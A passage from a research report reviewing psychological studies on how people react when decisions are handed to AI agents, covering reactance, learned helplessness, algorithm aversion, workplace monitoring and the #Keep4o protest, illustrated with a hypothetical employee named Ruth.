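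People also want to keep doing some everyday activities themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. For nine activities, one from each area of life, participants rated how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

| Area of life | Average (0–4) | Wanted AI to do all of it |
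|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Workplace and professional support | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Overall, people wanted AI to do the whole activity in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. For mental health, 31.8% wanted it to do nothing. The wider public is probably more reluctant than these respondents, 61.9% of whom had a positive attitude to AI.

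Respondents who worried more that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. A one-point increase in that worry went with a 0.08-point drop in their desire to delegate, whereas a one-point increase in trust went with a 0.47-point rise. Respondents also said they would pay for the help, with a median of $10 for a one-off service and $5 a month for a subscription, although in roughly 30% of cases they wanted it for free. These answers were all hypothetical, and it is much easier to say you would keep a task than to keep doing it when a working agent is available.

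Wheeler and colleagues emphasize that many respondents wanted AI to do much of the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted an agent to find appointment times and ask for approval before booking. Yet only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or control, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Most people may have assumed they would have the last word. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* objected to the lack of a confirmation step only after an agent had acted without one.

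### Decisions that people would rather not make

In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Hüholt (2026) tested whether people would delegate a moral decision. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people could make a real donation decision themselves or delegate it. More people wanted to delegate when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person.

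Delegating made participants feel less responsible, especially when they delegated to AI. When the decision had real consequences, they also changed their beliefs about what the AI could do, in ways that made delegating easier to justify.

Trust may not explain AI's appeal here. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people trusted AI agents less than human workers (3.02 against 3.41 on a five-point scale). Someone who wants relief from a hard choice may not need a delegate with good judgement, and a machine won't think less of them for asking. That last reason is speculative, but the drop in felt responsibility suggests that relief is at least part of the appeal.

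The thesis compares two possible delegates, so its finding is compatible with most people preferring to decide for themselves. The finding also makes it harder to distinguish contented delegation from rationalization. If people talk up the AI as they hand over the choice, they approve of the arrangement from the start, but only because they want to be rid of the decision. Even measuring Ruth's opinion on the day she signed up would be too late for a clean baseline.

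In another pair of experiments in the thesis, people could look at an explanation of an AI's decision in either a moral or a neutral scenario. Most did, but those who wanted to protect their existing attitudes looked less often, particularly when the AI's decision differed from theirs. So people may avoid information that would show them what they have given up.

### Why the results differ

These results seem to conflict, since people pay to keep decisions in some experiments and give them away in others. Part of the explanation may be whether people notice that they are choosing who decides. The experiments on decision rights made that choice explicit and gave it a price. A chatbot user who asks a question may never think of herself as giving up a right. Reactance theory would predict this difference, because people defend a freedom only if they notice it is at stake. But this can't explain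 the donation experiments, in which people also knew they were delegating.

The demands of the decision probably matter more there. Controlling one's own payoff in a simple task is quick and affects nobody else. Choosing for strangers brings responsibility, and a tricky puzzle takes effort. A person can want to keep the first kind of decision and be glad to lose the others without contradiction.

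Thumbs up and confidence ratings record how people feel within minutes of getting an answer, usually before anything has gone wrong. The regret came later, after people had sent the message and seen the reaction. Researchers who measure satisfaction early will therefore tend to find support for the fourth view, whether or not the satisfaction lasts.

Ruth could easily react differently to delegating each of her three tasks. Sorting email is mostly effort, and she would probably never miss it. Her calendar determines when she sees her colleagues and when she goes home, so she might want to keep the final say over it. Approving purchases makes her responsible for other people's money. She might be relieved to hand that over, particularly if the agent gets the blame for bad orders, and she might also convince herself that its judgement is better than it is.

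A researcher could test this by adapting the economists' method. Before the handover and again a year later, the researcher would ask Ruth how much money she would accept to give up the right to approve orders, after allowing for the time approvals take. A low price both times would suggest that Ruth never cared much about the decision. If the price fell over the year, she may have rationalized the handover or stopped thinking of approvals as hers to decide. If it stayed high, that would mean she minded losing the decision, even if she rarely complained.

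## Does expected control decide between fighting and giving up?

Suppose Ruth still minds losing the authority to approve purchases. Wortman and Brehm's 1975 model implies that she may first fight to get it back and later stop trying, because her response depends on how much control she still expects to have.

### The combined model

When the agent arrives, Ruth expects that clicking "reject" will stop an order. The first time it fails, she loses control she believed she had, so she gets angry, tries harder and wants the decision back more than before. Each further failure lowers her expectation, until she expects nothing from clicking and becomes helpless. A colleague who never expected the button to work would not fight.

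The more the outcome matters to someone, the stronger both reactions should be. The table shows the model's predictions of how hard people will try, compared with someone who has not failed.

| | After a few failures | After many failures |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome matters little | About the same, or slightly harder | Less hard |
| The outcome matters a lot | Much harder | Much less hard |

Effort should therefore rise and then fall as failures accumulate, whereas the original helplessness theory predicts only the fall. Hejka (1994), in *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, a thesis that reviews much of this research, points out that the theory does not predict better performance after limited failure. The sociologist Peggy Thoits describes the disagreement as one about timing. Both models predict that people who see bad events as uncontrollable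 will try less often to solve the problem, but helplessness theory predicts this will happen fairly quickly, while Wortman and Brehm predict it will happen eventually. Evidence that people give up after a long run of failures fits both models, so only an early rise in effort favours the combined model.

Wortman and Brehm argued that when control really is impossible, trying to exert it may be more stressful than staying passive, so the best training might teach people to tell controllable situations from uncontrollable ones. If Ruth's override does nothing, for example, she loses little by ignoring it.

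### One unsolvable problem or four

Experimenters have usually tested the model by giving students unsolvable problems and then a solvable task. The model predicts that a few unsolvable problems will improve performance on the later task and that many will harm it.

The first hint came a year before the model, in *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control* (Roth and Bootzin, 1974). Roth and Bootzin gave some of their 28 undergraduates random feedback on concept-learning problems, which made the problems unsolvable. In a later session, the image on the screen sometimes blurred, and they counted how often students stood up or went to fetch help. They expected the students who had received random feedback to sit still, but those students got up more often than the others, and more often after two unsolvable problems than after one. Roth and Bootzin suggested that people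 become assertive after a little failure and passive after a lot. They observed only the assertive response, though, and according to Hejka, the students who got up more did not solve later problems any better.

Roth and Kubal (1975), in *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance*, looked for both parts of the curve. They gave 63 undergraduates either one or three unsolvable problems and varied how important the task seemed, for example by linking it to intelligence. Some students did better afterwards and others did worse, as the model predicts. More failure and greater importance each made helplessness more likely. It is less clear that importance also made students fight harder at first, because Hejka's thesis gives two conflicting accounts of what happened after one problem.

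The clearest contrast comes from Mikulincer's *Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems* (1988). He sorted undergraduates by whether they usually blamed bad events on themselves or on circumstances, then gave them zero, one or four unsolvable problems. After one problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than those who blamed circumstances, and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse. Self-blamers may fight harder at first, and take repeated failure harder, because they think a better effort would have worked. If so, an employee who assumes she is using the override wrongly will try harder at first than a colleague who blames the software, but will give up after repeated failure.

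Several other teams found the same switch. In experiments by Pittman and Pittman in 1979 and 1980, students given fewer unsolvable problems did better than untreated students, while those given more did worse. What students believed about the problems also mattered. In 1977 Tennen and Eller repeated Roth and Kubal's experiment and told some students that the three problems were getting harder. These students did slightly but not significantly better than the control groups, while those who thought the problems were getting easier did worse. People who can blame a task's difficulty apparently have less reason to expect to fail at the next one.

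Barber's 1989 experiment tested the shape of the curve most directly and did not find the predicted shape. Six groups of students tried to stop a quiet tone they could not control, for between 5 and 30 trials depending on the group. Only the groups with 10 and 30 trials did worse afterwards than students who had control, and the rest performed about as well as untreated students. Barber suggested that people run out of simple ideas, recover when they think of new ones, and then run out again. The tone may also have been too mild for students to care about stopping it, in which case Wortman and Brehm would expect little resistance.

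### What a low score means

Poor performance on the later task is an ambiguous measure of helplessness. Wortman and Brehm themselves argued that some participants who looked helpless might be showing reactance by doing badly on purpose to spite the experimenter. That may be true, but if both better and worse performance can count as reactance, the model becomes very hard to refute.

In 1981, Snyder, Smoller and colleagues tested whether students were acting out of spite. They gave students unsolvable problems, then told some of them that background music would help them on the next task. Spiteful students should have done worse, but this group did better.

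Students may also stop trying in order to protect their self-esteem, since failing without effort is less embarrassing than failing with it. In 1978 Frankel and Snyder gave students anagrams after solvable or unsolvable problems. When the students were told that the anagrams were moderately difficult, those who had faced unsolvable problems did worse. When they were told that the anagrams were very difficult, the gap disappeared and even reversed slightly. This fits the self-esteem explanation, because students could now try without risking embarrassment, but it is odd if they had learned that effort was useless. Other results count against the self-esteem explanation. Hagen and Medway found no such effect among schoolgirls in 1989. In the same year, Kofta and Sedek found that students did just as badly after random feedback when nobody told them that they had failed.

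If embarrassment explains much of the laboratory evidence, that evidence is a poor guide to Ruth's behavior, because a broken override doesn't reflect on her intelligence.

A more basic problem is that few of these experiments show that expected control caused the change. Barber and Winefield found in 1986 that students did worse after unsolvable problems even though, on average, they still rated themselves as somewhat in control. In a 1989 experiment, Mikulincer told some students that their results would help to reform the education system and others that the experiment was unimportant. Unsolvable problems lowered both groups' expectations of success, but only the students who thought the work was important did worse on the next task than comparable students who had had control. Low expectations apparently hurt performance only when people also cared about the work, which fits the combined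 model better than the original helplessness theory.

By 1982 Wortman had doubts about this style of research. In *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes*, Silver, Wortman and Klos (1982) accepted that uncontrollable outcomes reliably harm later performance, but argued that the cause might not be an expectation of no control. They also suspected that participants might hide what they thought of the experiment, and urged researchers to study uncontrollable events in real life.

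### Losing a job

Unemployment is one such event. In *Unemployment stress*, Baum, Fleming and Reddy (1986) compared employed people with people who had been out of work for different lengths of time. The unemployed had more stress hormones in their urine and did worse on behavioural tasks. Those who had lost their jobs recently showed signs of reactance, while those out of work for longer showed signs of helplessness. Baum's earlier paper with Gatchel, *Cognitive determinants of reaction to uncontrollable events* (1981), had examined how reactance and helplessness develop.

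Wortman and Brehm predicted this pattern, which here follows a loss much more serious than an unsolvable puzzle. But the study compared different people at different stages. Those who fought hardest may have found work and left the unemployed group, so that the more passive remained. The pattern would then appear even if nobody had changed.

*Personal control in organizations*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, tested Wortman and Brehm's combined model on behaviour closer to office work, such as the goals people set themselves and whether they asked for feedback. The model's predictions failed, and the results fitted helplessness theory. But participants who had experienced different amounts of uncontrollability did not differ significantly in how much control they expected over the next task, and helplessness theory predicts no difference in behaviour when expectations are the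 same. The dissertation suggests that the manipulation was too weak. Because expectations did not change significantly, the experiment can't show how such a change would affect behaviour, and its results are not strong evidence against the combined model.

The model has held up as a rough description. Several laboratory studies found that people do better after one or two failures and worse after several, and helplessness theory alone does not explain the improvement. The evidence is much weaker on where the turning point comes. Some researchers found that performance dropped after three unsolvable problems, and others found no drop after four or even six. Unless the model predicts in advance how many failures it takes, almost any result from a single amount of failure is compatible with it. It therefore can't help Ruth's manager predict whether she will give up after her third rejection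 or her thirtieth.

### When the effort is worth it

Brehm later helped develop another theory, now called motivational intensity theory, that also predicts a rise and fall but depends on how hard the task is, not on how often somebody has failed. People put in as much effort as a goal seems to require, so they try harder as the task gets harder. Once success looks impossible or would take more effort than the goal is worth, their effort drops sharply. Schumpe and Leander, summarizing how this applies to reactance, write that people are least motivated when restoring a freedom is either very easy or impossible.

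Suppose the company lets Ruth opt out of automated approvals by filling in a form, and getting the decision back is worth 30 minutes of her time. The table shows what she should do if the form takes 5, 20 or 40 minutes.

| Time the form takes | Time she spends if it is sure to work | Lowest chance of success at which she should still try |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 in 6 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 in 3 |
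| 40 minutes | None | Never |

The last column extends the theory by assuming that Ruth weighs the time against the chance of success, so a form with a 50% chance of working is worth 15 minutes to her. The lowest chance she should accept is the length of the form in minutes divided by 30.

The time Ruth spends on the form is a poor measure of how much she minds. She spends four times as long on the 20-minute form as on the 5-minute form, and no time on the 40-minute one, although the decision matters equally to her in all three cases.

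Reactance raises the amount of effort Ruth is willing to make. In a 2015 article, Wright, Agatarap and Mlynski proposed that whether she acts on this willingness depends on what "can, will, and must be done", in the words of *New Directions in Reactance Research*. Suppose a curt memo from head office makes Ruth so angry that the decision is now worth 45 minutes to her. She will complete a 40-minute form that she would otherwise have ignored. But if the form takes 5 minutes, she will spend 5 minutes on it whether or not she is angry, so an observer could not detect the reactance.

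The theory fits the idea of reactance well, but Wright and colleagues themselves called for more research on how the difficulty of restoring a freedom affects people's efforts.

### Passive or approving

Laurin and colleagues also treated expected control as the deciding factor, but they predicted that people who stop expecting control will approve of the restriction, whereas Wortman and Brehm predicted only that they will become passive. Wortman and Brehm also expected this change to require repeated failure, while Laurin and colleagues found approval within minutes among people who had not tried to resist.

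Schumpe and Leander suggest that motivational intensity could explain why a restriction provokes less reactance once it has taken effect, since it is then harder to undo. This explains why people stop resisting the restriction but not why they would start to approve of it.

Changing the form could help tell these accounts apart. Suppose it takes 40 minutes and Ruth has never filled it in. The company then shortens it to 20 minutes and makes sure it will work. If only the length stopped her, the decision is still worth 30 minutes of her time, so she will fill it in. If she has rationalized the handover, the decision may now be worth only 10 minutes, so she will leave the form alone and say she prefers the agent. If she is helpless, she will also leave it alone but say she wants the decision back.

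An even better study would compare two ways that people come to expect no control. A researcher could tell some employees on the first day that the agent's decisions are final, and give others an override that fails ten times in a row. Both groups should then expect no control. If the first group values approvals less than before, while the second still values them but has stopped trying, then each theory is right about a different situation. This result seems quite likely, because somebody who has spent weeks fighting for a decision may find it hard to pretend that it never mattered.

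### An override that rarely works

Many automated systems offer appeals that seldom succeed. Suppose an appeal against one of the agent's orders takes Ruth 5 minutes and works one time in ten, and winning it is worth 30 minutes to her. According to the table above, appealing is not worth her time, because she needs at least a one-in-six chance of winning.

At first, she does not know the odds. Suppose she starts by guessing that half of all appeals succeed, as if she had already seen one success and one failure, and updates the guess after each result. Her estimate is 1 in 3 after one refusal, 1 in 4 after two, and 1 in 7 after five, so she stops. If 10% of appeals actually succeed, the chance that the first five all fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Most people who reasoned like Ruth would therefore stop without winning. Their conclusion would be correct, and they could reach it without being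 helpless in any clinical sense.

The calculation leaves out the early fight. On Wortman and Brehm's account, an employee who trusts the word "override" should react most strongly to its first few failures, perhaps by going to her manager as well as appealing. A company that advertises human control and doesn't provide it may therefore get more anger at first than one that promises nothing. Her beliefs may matter more than the actual odds, as with the useless button in Glass and Singer's noise experiment. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (Meier, Meine and colleagues, 2025) found that perceived control predicted how people felt about stressors over and above objective control.

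Occasional success could keep people trying longer. Hejka cites a 1978 study by Nation and Massad in which people who had succeeded half the time persisted longer through later failure than people who had always succeeded. This may not hold at a success rate of 10%, but it suggests that an appeal that sometimes works will discourage people more slowly than one that never does.

Once the early anger has passed, the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many people object. Suppose three employees would spend up to 10, 30 and 60 minutes, respectively, to win an appeal. If success is certain, all three will complete a 5-minute form, two a 20-minute form and only one a 40-minute form. A manager who sees appeals fall by two thirds may conclude that staff like the agent more, even though only the length of the form has changed.

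Laurin and colleagues' participants still wanted what a rule would take away when they had a slim chance of escaping it, but nobody asked them to spend 20 minutes on a form. Under the absoluteness account, an appeal that rarely succeeds may therefore leave employees with enough hope to keep resenting the system but too little to act, which this report calls resignation. Employees who were told plainly that they could not appeal might approve of the agent more, although they would have even less control.

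Repairing the appeal might not bring people back either. In 1980 McReynolds argued that some supposedly helpless people never discover that the rules have changed, because they have stopped trying the things that would show them. In an earlier experiment with Stegman, students spent 50 trials pressing a button that could not stop a loud sound. Then, without announcement, pressing it four times began to stop the sound. Six of the ten students who had received misleading success signals had settled on a false rule, often that one press was correct, and did badly because they stuck to it. Hejka objects that students could hardly notice a change when nothing separated one phase from the next. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of helplessness, but a company that fixed its override without telling Ruth would leave her in the same position.

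## Does it matter who starts the handover?

Reactance theory implies that Ruth will want her decisions back more if head office brought in the agent than if she signed up for it herself. This is hard to test in real offices because people who sign up for an agent mostly want one, and those who dislike the idea don't sign up. Volunteers would therefore be happier than people who were given an agent, even if choosing made no difference. In *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks to AI*, for example, Ahmad Husairi (2024) found across three experiments that handing purchasing to AI reduced consumers' sense that they were choosing and deciding, and made them less likely to adopt it. People put off in this way would not be among the volunteers. A fair test has to assign people at random, give them the same help, and vary only who asked for it.

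### Help that nobody asked for

Harari and Amir (2025) came close to this in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. In two vignette experiments, full-time workers in the United States read a short scenario in which they were preparing a presentation for work, then said how they would react.

In the first experiment, 761 people read either that they had asked for help or that a message offering it had popped up while they were working. The helper was ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In the second, 571 people read about an AI add-on for PowerPoint that either helped when they asked, offered help and waited for a yes, or attached a draft without asking. Everyone then rated how much the helper threatened their view of themselves (for example, "This helper makes me question my competence") and how willing they would be to accept the help. Higher numbers mean more threat or more willingness.

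| | Felt threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Asked a colleague | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague offered unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| Asked ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT offered unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Asked the add-on | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Add-on offered and waited | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Add-on went ahead | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help in every comparison. With AI, the difference was about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call small, and the average threat rating never passed the middle of the scale. The difference was three times larger when the helper was a colleague.

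Asking for help didn't make AI as welcome as a person. Participants were about as willing to accept unrequested help from a colleague as help they had requested from ChatGPT. Harari and Amir suggest that a norm of give and take makes people more open to help from colleagues, and that this norm doesn't extend to machines. Some of the unease may also be about AI in general, since *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) found that describing an AI as autonomous made people see AI as more of a threat.

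Harari and Amir expected an offer of help to feel less threatening than help the add-on gave without asking, because the person could decline the offer. They found no reliable difference, and concluded that a confirmation step may not be enough. But in their scenario, the add-on that didn't ask only attached a draft, which the worker could delete, so neither version took a decision away from the worker.

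The students in *Assistant or Actor?* reacted much more strongly when an agent completed an action. They rated how much they wanted it to ask first on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.65 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. High stakes can't explain this, because the task with the highest stakes, checking which file to submit for a grade, got the lowest rating. The agent only gave advice on that task, whereas the email reached another person and nobody could unsend it. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have let a person review the draft.

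That student started the handover but still wanted to make the final decision. Ruth might feel the same. An agent that drafts an order unprompted may only irritate her, even if head office installed it, while an agent that places the order may anger her even if she signed up for it herself.

The threat that Harari and Amir measured also differs from reactance. A worker who feels this threat takes the help as a slight on her competence, whereas a reactant worker sees someone else making a decision that belongs to her. Harari and Amir propose that an assistant could praise the user's work before offering to improve it, which might soothe hurt pride but should do little for someone who wants the decision back.

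Hurt pride seems to explain only part of their result. In the second experiment, willingness to accept help was 0.47 points lower for each extra point of felt threat. Multiplying this by the increase in threat accounts for roughly half of the fall in willingness. The same calculation for ChatGPT in the first experiment, where the figure was 0.42 points, accounts for about a quarter. Reactance or annoyance at the interruption could explain some of the rest, but neither experiment measured them. The experiments also recorded only what people thought they would do after reading a few lines, and people who resent a pop-up at first may come to depend on it within days.

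*Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks that a system reassigned with tasks that users reassigned themselves. According to the summary in *Assistant or Actor?*, people who started the delegation felt more in control and more satisfied, while delegation that the system started could trigger reactance. This matches the prediction of reactance theory and the direction of Harari and Amir's results.

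### What an imposed system is for

People seem to care a great deal about why a company wants a handover, which the distinction between imposed and chosen handovers leaves out. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) studied people who had no say in whether anyone monitored them. They varied whether a person or an algorithm did the monitoring and, in their last experiment, what the monitoring was for.

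In one experiment, 117 students in small groups on Zoom invented ideas for theme parks while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them. The feed was just an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, the watcher told the group in writing that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for one part of a park.

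Students who thought an algorithm was watching felt less autonomous than students watched by a person (3.91 against 4.61) and produced fewer ideas (6.18 against 7.74). When the researchers asked for feedback on the study, 11.7% of the algorithm group criticized the monitoring, compared with none of the other group. The gap was wider in an earlier version with 157 students (30.9% against 6.6%), but in that version the research assistant visited the group only to deliver the message aloud, so the two conditions differed in more than who or what was watching.

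Schlund and Zitek count both the criticism and the lower output as resistance. The criticism is the more convincing evidence. Students who felt less autonomous were more likely to criticize, but they did not produce fewer ideas, so the lower output may reflect stress or distraction. Most students under the algorithm criticized nothing when they had the chance, so a manager who relied on complaints would have heard from only a minority.

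In the last experiment, 814 people imagined a phone sales job where either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls. For some, the purpose was to evaluate them, and for others it was to give them feedback to help them develop. The table shows how strongly they intended to quit, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Algorithm analyses the calls | Person analyses the calls |
|---|---|---|
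| To evaluate the worker | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To help the worker develop | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, replacing the algorithm with a person lowered the intention to quit by 0.28 points, just short of statistical significance. Keeping the algorithm but changing its purpose lowered it by 0.86 points. If real employees respond similarly, head office could reduce Ruth's resistance by using the agent's records to help her rather than judge her, even though she never asked for the agent. She would also have some reason to check that the records were being used this way, because the experiment changed only what people read about the purpose.

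### A small power to adjust

A company can also impose a system but let staff adjust what it produces. The early evidence that this makes people more willing to use the system comes from three experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). The experiments started from the finding that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

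Participants predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardized mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They earned more for better predictions. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only some participants could change the model's forecasts, and only within limits.

| | Chose to use the model |
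|---|---|
| **First experiment (288 people)** | |
| No changes allowed | 32% |
| Could change 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Could change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| **Second experiment (816 people)** | |
| No changes allowed | 47% |
| Could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Being able to change the forecasts mattered a lot, but the size of the permitted change made no detectable difference. The smallest permitted change was two percentiles, which is very little when the model is typically wrong by 17.5. In the second experiment the bonus fell by 10 cents for every five percentiles of average error, so a change that small could move it by 10 cents at most. People used only part of the change they were allowed, adjusting by 1.33 percentiles on average when the limit was 2 and by 5 when it was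 10.

The third experiment assigned each of 818 people a method for their first ten forecasts. Participants who had to accept the model's forecasts were less satisfied than those who could adjust them, and those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could adjust them without limit. Everyone then learned how accurate they had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use them without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had not.

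So having a little control in the first round seems to have made people more willing to give up all control in the second. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another possible reason. Participants who only received the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they never saw their own mistakes and may have overrated their judgement.

People seem to want some say over a judgement that isn't theirs, whether a person or an algorithm made it. In a supplementary experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who would use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use the model's from 46% to 69%.

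### Does nominal control calm people down?

Participants in these experiments benefited from accepting the model, which was more accurate than they were. Those who could adjust it made smaller errors and earned more than those who could only use it unchanged or not at all, because more of them used it. But being able to adjust a system slightly might make people just as willing to accept one that served them badly, if they couldn't easily tell.

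If Ruth's company let her change the value of any order by up to 2%, she might accept the agent much more readily, judging by Dietvorst and colleagues' findings. Yet she would have almost no control in Maier and Seligman's sense, because deliveries would be nearly the same whatever she did.

This is still different from a fake control. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants exactly how much they could change, and their changes took effect. Glass and Singer's students believed a button could stop the noise, but it could not. A company that shows Ruth an override that does nothing is closer to Glass and Singer's experiment, and she could find out by pressing it.

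Harari and Amir's second experiment, a newer test of a related idea, found that the power to refuse an offer did not make it feel less threatening. The results may differ because the participants were judging different things. Dietvorst's participants were deciding whether to adopt a flawed tool, and being able to correct it addressed their main worry. Harari and Amir's participants were reacting to an assistant that had already interrupted them with an offer that implied doubt about their work, and being able to refuse the offer did not remove that implication. If this is right, small controls help more when people are deciding whether to use a system than when they feel it has intruded on them.

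Neither study measured anger about a lost freedom, so they don't show that small controls reduce reactance. Such controls might only postpone it. In the forecasting experiments, average adjustments stayed well within the limits, and people who never reach a limit have little reason to resent it. But Ruth might push back when she wants to stop an order and finds she can only cut it by 2%, as she might over the $400 order.

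### The #Keep4o protest

People in these experiments had little to lose. Many ChatGPT users, by contrast, already relied on GPT-4o when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 6–7 August 2025 and removed access to the older model for most users. Protests began within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days he acknowledged the complaints, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

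Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and sorted what people said into themes.

About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes. One creative professional called it a partner in the business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. About 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. Some users had named their chatbot and did not accept that the same character could run on another model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

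Others objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. Customers complained that they had paid for a choice of models, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai wanted to know whether people who felt deprived of a choice protested differently from people who were simply upset. Lai used lists of words and phrases to score how strongly each post described a lost choice, and to identify posts that made claims about users' rights or expressed grief and attachment.

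| How the post described a lost choice | Posts | Claimed rights | Expressed grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Said that a choice had gone | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Used words such as "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that described the change as forced were more than three times as likely as the rest to claim rights, but no more likely to express grief. Lai regards this as consistent with reactance, and the contrast suggests that being forced arouses something other than sadness at the loss. Posts that said only that a choice had gone looked like those that never mentioned it, so feeling coerced may matter more than losing the option.

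The 51.6% represents only 16 posts, however. A person who writes that a company "forced" something on her is also likely to mention her rights, because both make the same complaint, so part of the link may be true almost by definition. Roughly nine in ten of the posts that claimed rights did not explicitly describe a lost choice, at least in words on the lists. Lai reports that the lists missed many posts that human readers would have included, and treats the results as associations, not proof that the loss of choice caused the protest.

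The sample has other limits. The accounts averaged nearly four posts each, so a few prolific users could have shaped the percentages. The period also includes the days after OpenAI relented, when some users thanked the company. Above all, people who use a protest hashtag are nearly all protesters, so the study describes how they protested but can't show what share of GPT-4o's users minded, or how many preferred GPT-5 and never posted.

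Lai also suggests why these users complained instead of leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", where dissatisfied customers go elsewhere, from "voice", where they stay and demand change. Users could have moved to a rival chatbot, but GPT-4o existed only on OpenAI's service, and if Rui could only be Rui there, no rival could replace Rui. Few posts mentioned moving. This fits Brehm's expectation that people react more strongly when nothing else can meet the same need.

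OpenAI reportedly withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in early 2026, this time for good, and the two theories predict different responses. Laurin and colleagues' account predicts that once users believed the loss was final, they would start to think less of GPT-4o or better of its successors. Wortman and Brehm's account predicts that the success of the first protest would raise users' expectations of control, so they would fight at least as hard the second time and give up only after repeated failure.

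A drop in posts under the hashtag could mean that users had come to prefer the newer models, that they still missed GPT-4o but saw no point in saying so, or that the angriest had left, so counting posts would not settle the question. Researchers would need to ask the same users, before and after the final withdrawal, how much they valued GPT-4o and whether they thought OpenAI might restore it again. The posts Lai studied end on 14 August 2025 and cover only the first round.

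### Defending the delegation

The #Keep4o protesters had let GPT-4o into their writing, businesses and emotional lives, mostly by choice. They were fighting to keep it there, not to get back work they used to do themselves.

Reactance theory can explain this, because being able to delegate is a freedom that people can lose. The table shows what the theory predicts for Ruth, depending on what she does now and what the company changes.

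| | Ruth approves orders herself | Ruth has chosen to let the agent approve them |
|---|---|---|
| The company requires everyone to use the agent | She resists, to keep the decision | Little resistance, though she may dislike losing the option to stop |
| The company bans the agent | Little resistance, unless she was planning to use it | She resists, to keep the agent |

In *A Human-in-Control Model*, Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2026) develop a theory about both kinds of workplace. They argue that what matters is whether a worker's wish to delegate matches what the workplace encourages or allows, a fit they call contextual congruence. Most earlier research on how people adapt to technology covers technology that an employer introduces. Afiouni and Pinsonneault add the case of workers who want to delegate to AI but are not allowed to, which they describe as a disruption through deprivation.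 In their model, workers keep or regain a sense of control through one of four combinations of changing their situation and adjusting to it.

The model is theoretical, so it can't show how often workers who lose an agent fight to get it back. But under the model, workers may experience delegating as a way of being in control, and a ban on it as a loss of control. The participants who told Beacock and colleagues that AI made them more capable would probably see it that way.

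Reactance is not the only possible explanation for such protests, since people also complain about losing a tool simply because it was useful. Many #Keep4o users, for example, thought GPT-5 was less creative. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing an agent that the company bans with one that disappears because its maker goes bankrupt. Ruth would lose the same help either way, but somebody would have taken it from her only if it was banned. If she is much angrier about the ban, reactance is probably part of the reason. If she is equally upset by both, she mostly misses the help.

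The distinction would matter to a manager who discovers that the agent has been approving bad orders. If Ruth mainly misses the help, another way of saving her time might satisfy her. If she feels that the company has taken away her right to delegate, she may keep defending the agent even after seeing the bad orders. A colleague who had the same agent forced on him may be glad to see it go.

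## Does slow change prevent pushback?

Handovers that people start themselves tend to be slow, while those a company imposes tend to happen on a particular date. If slow handovers provoke fewer complaints, the reason could be speed or consent. The #Keep4o protest doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because OpenAI's change was both sudden and imposed.

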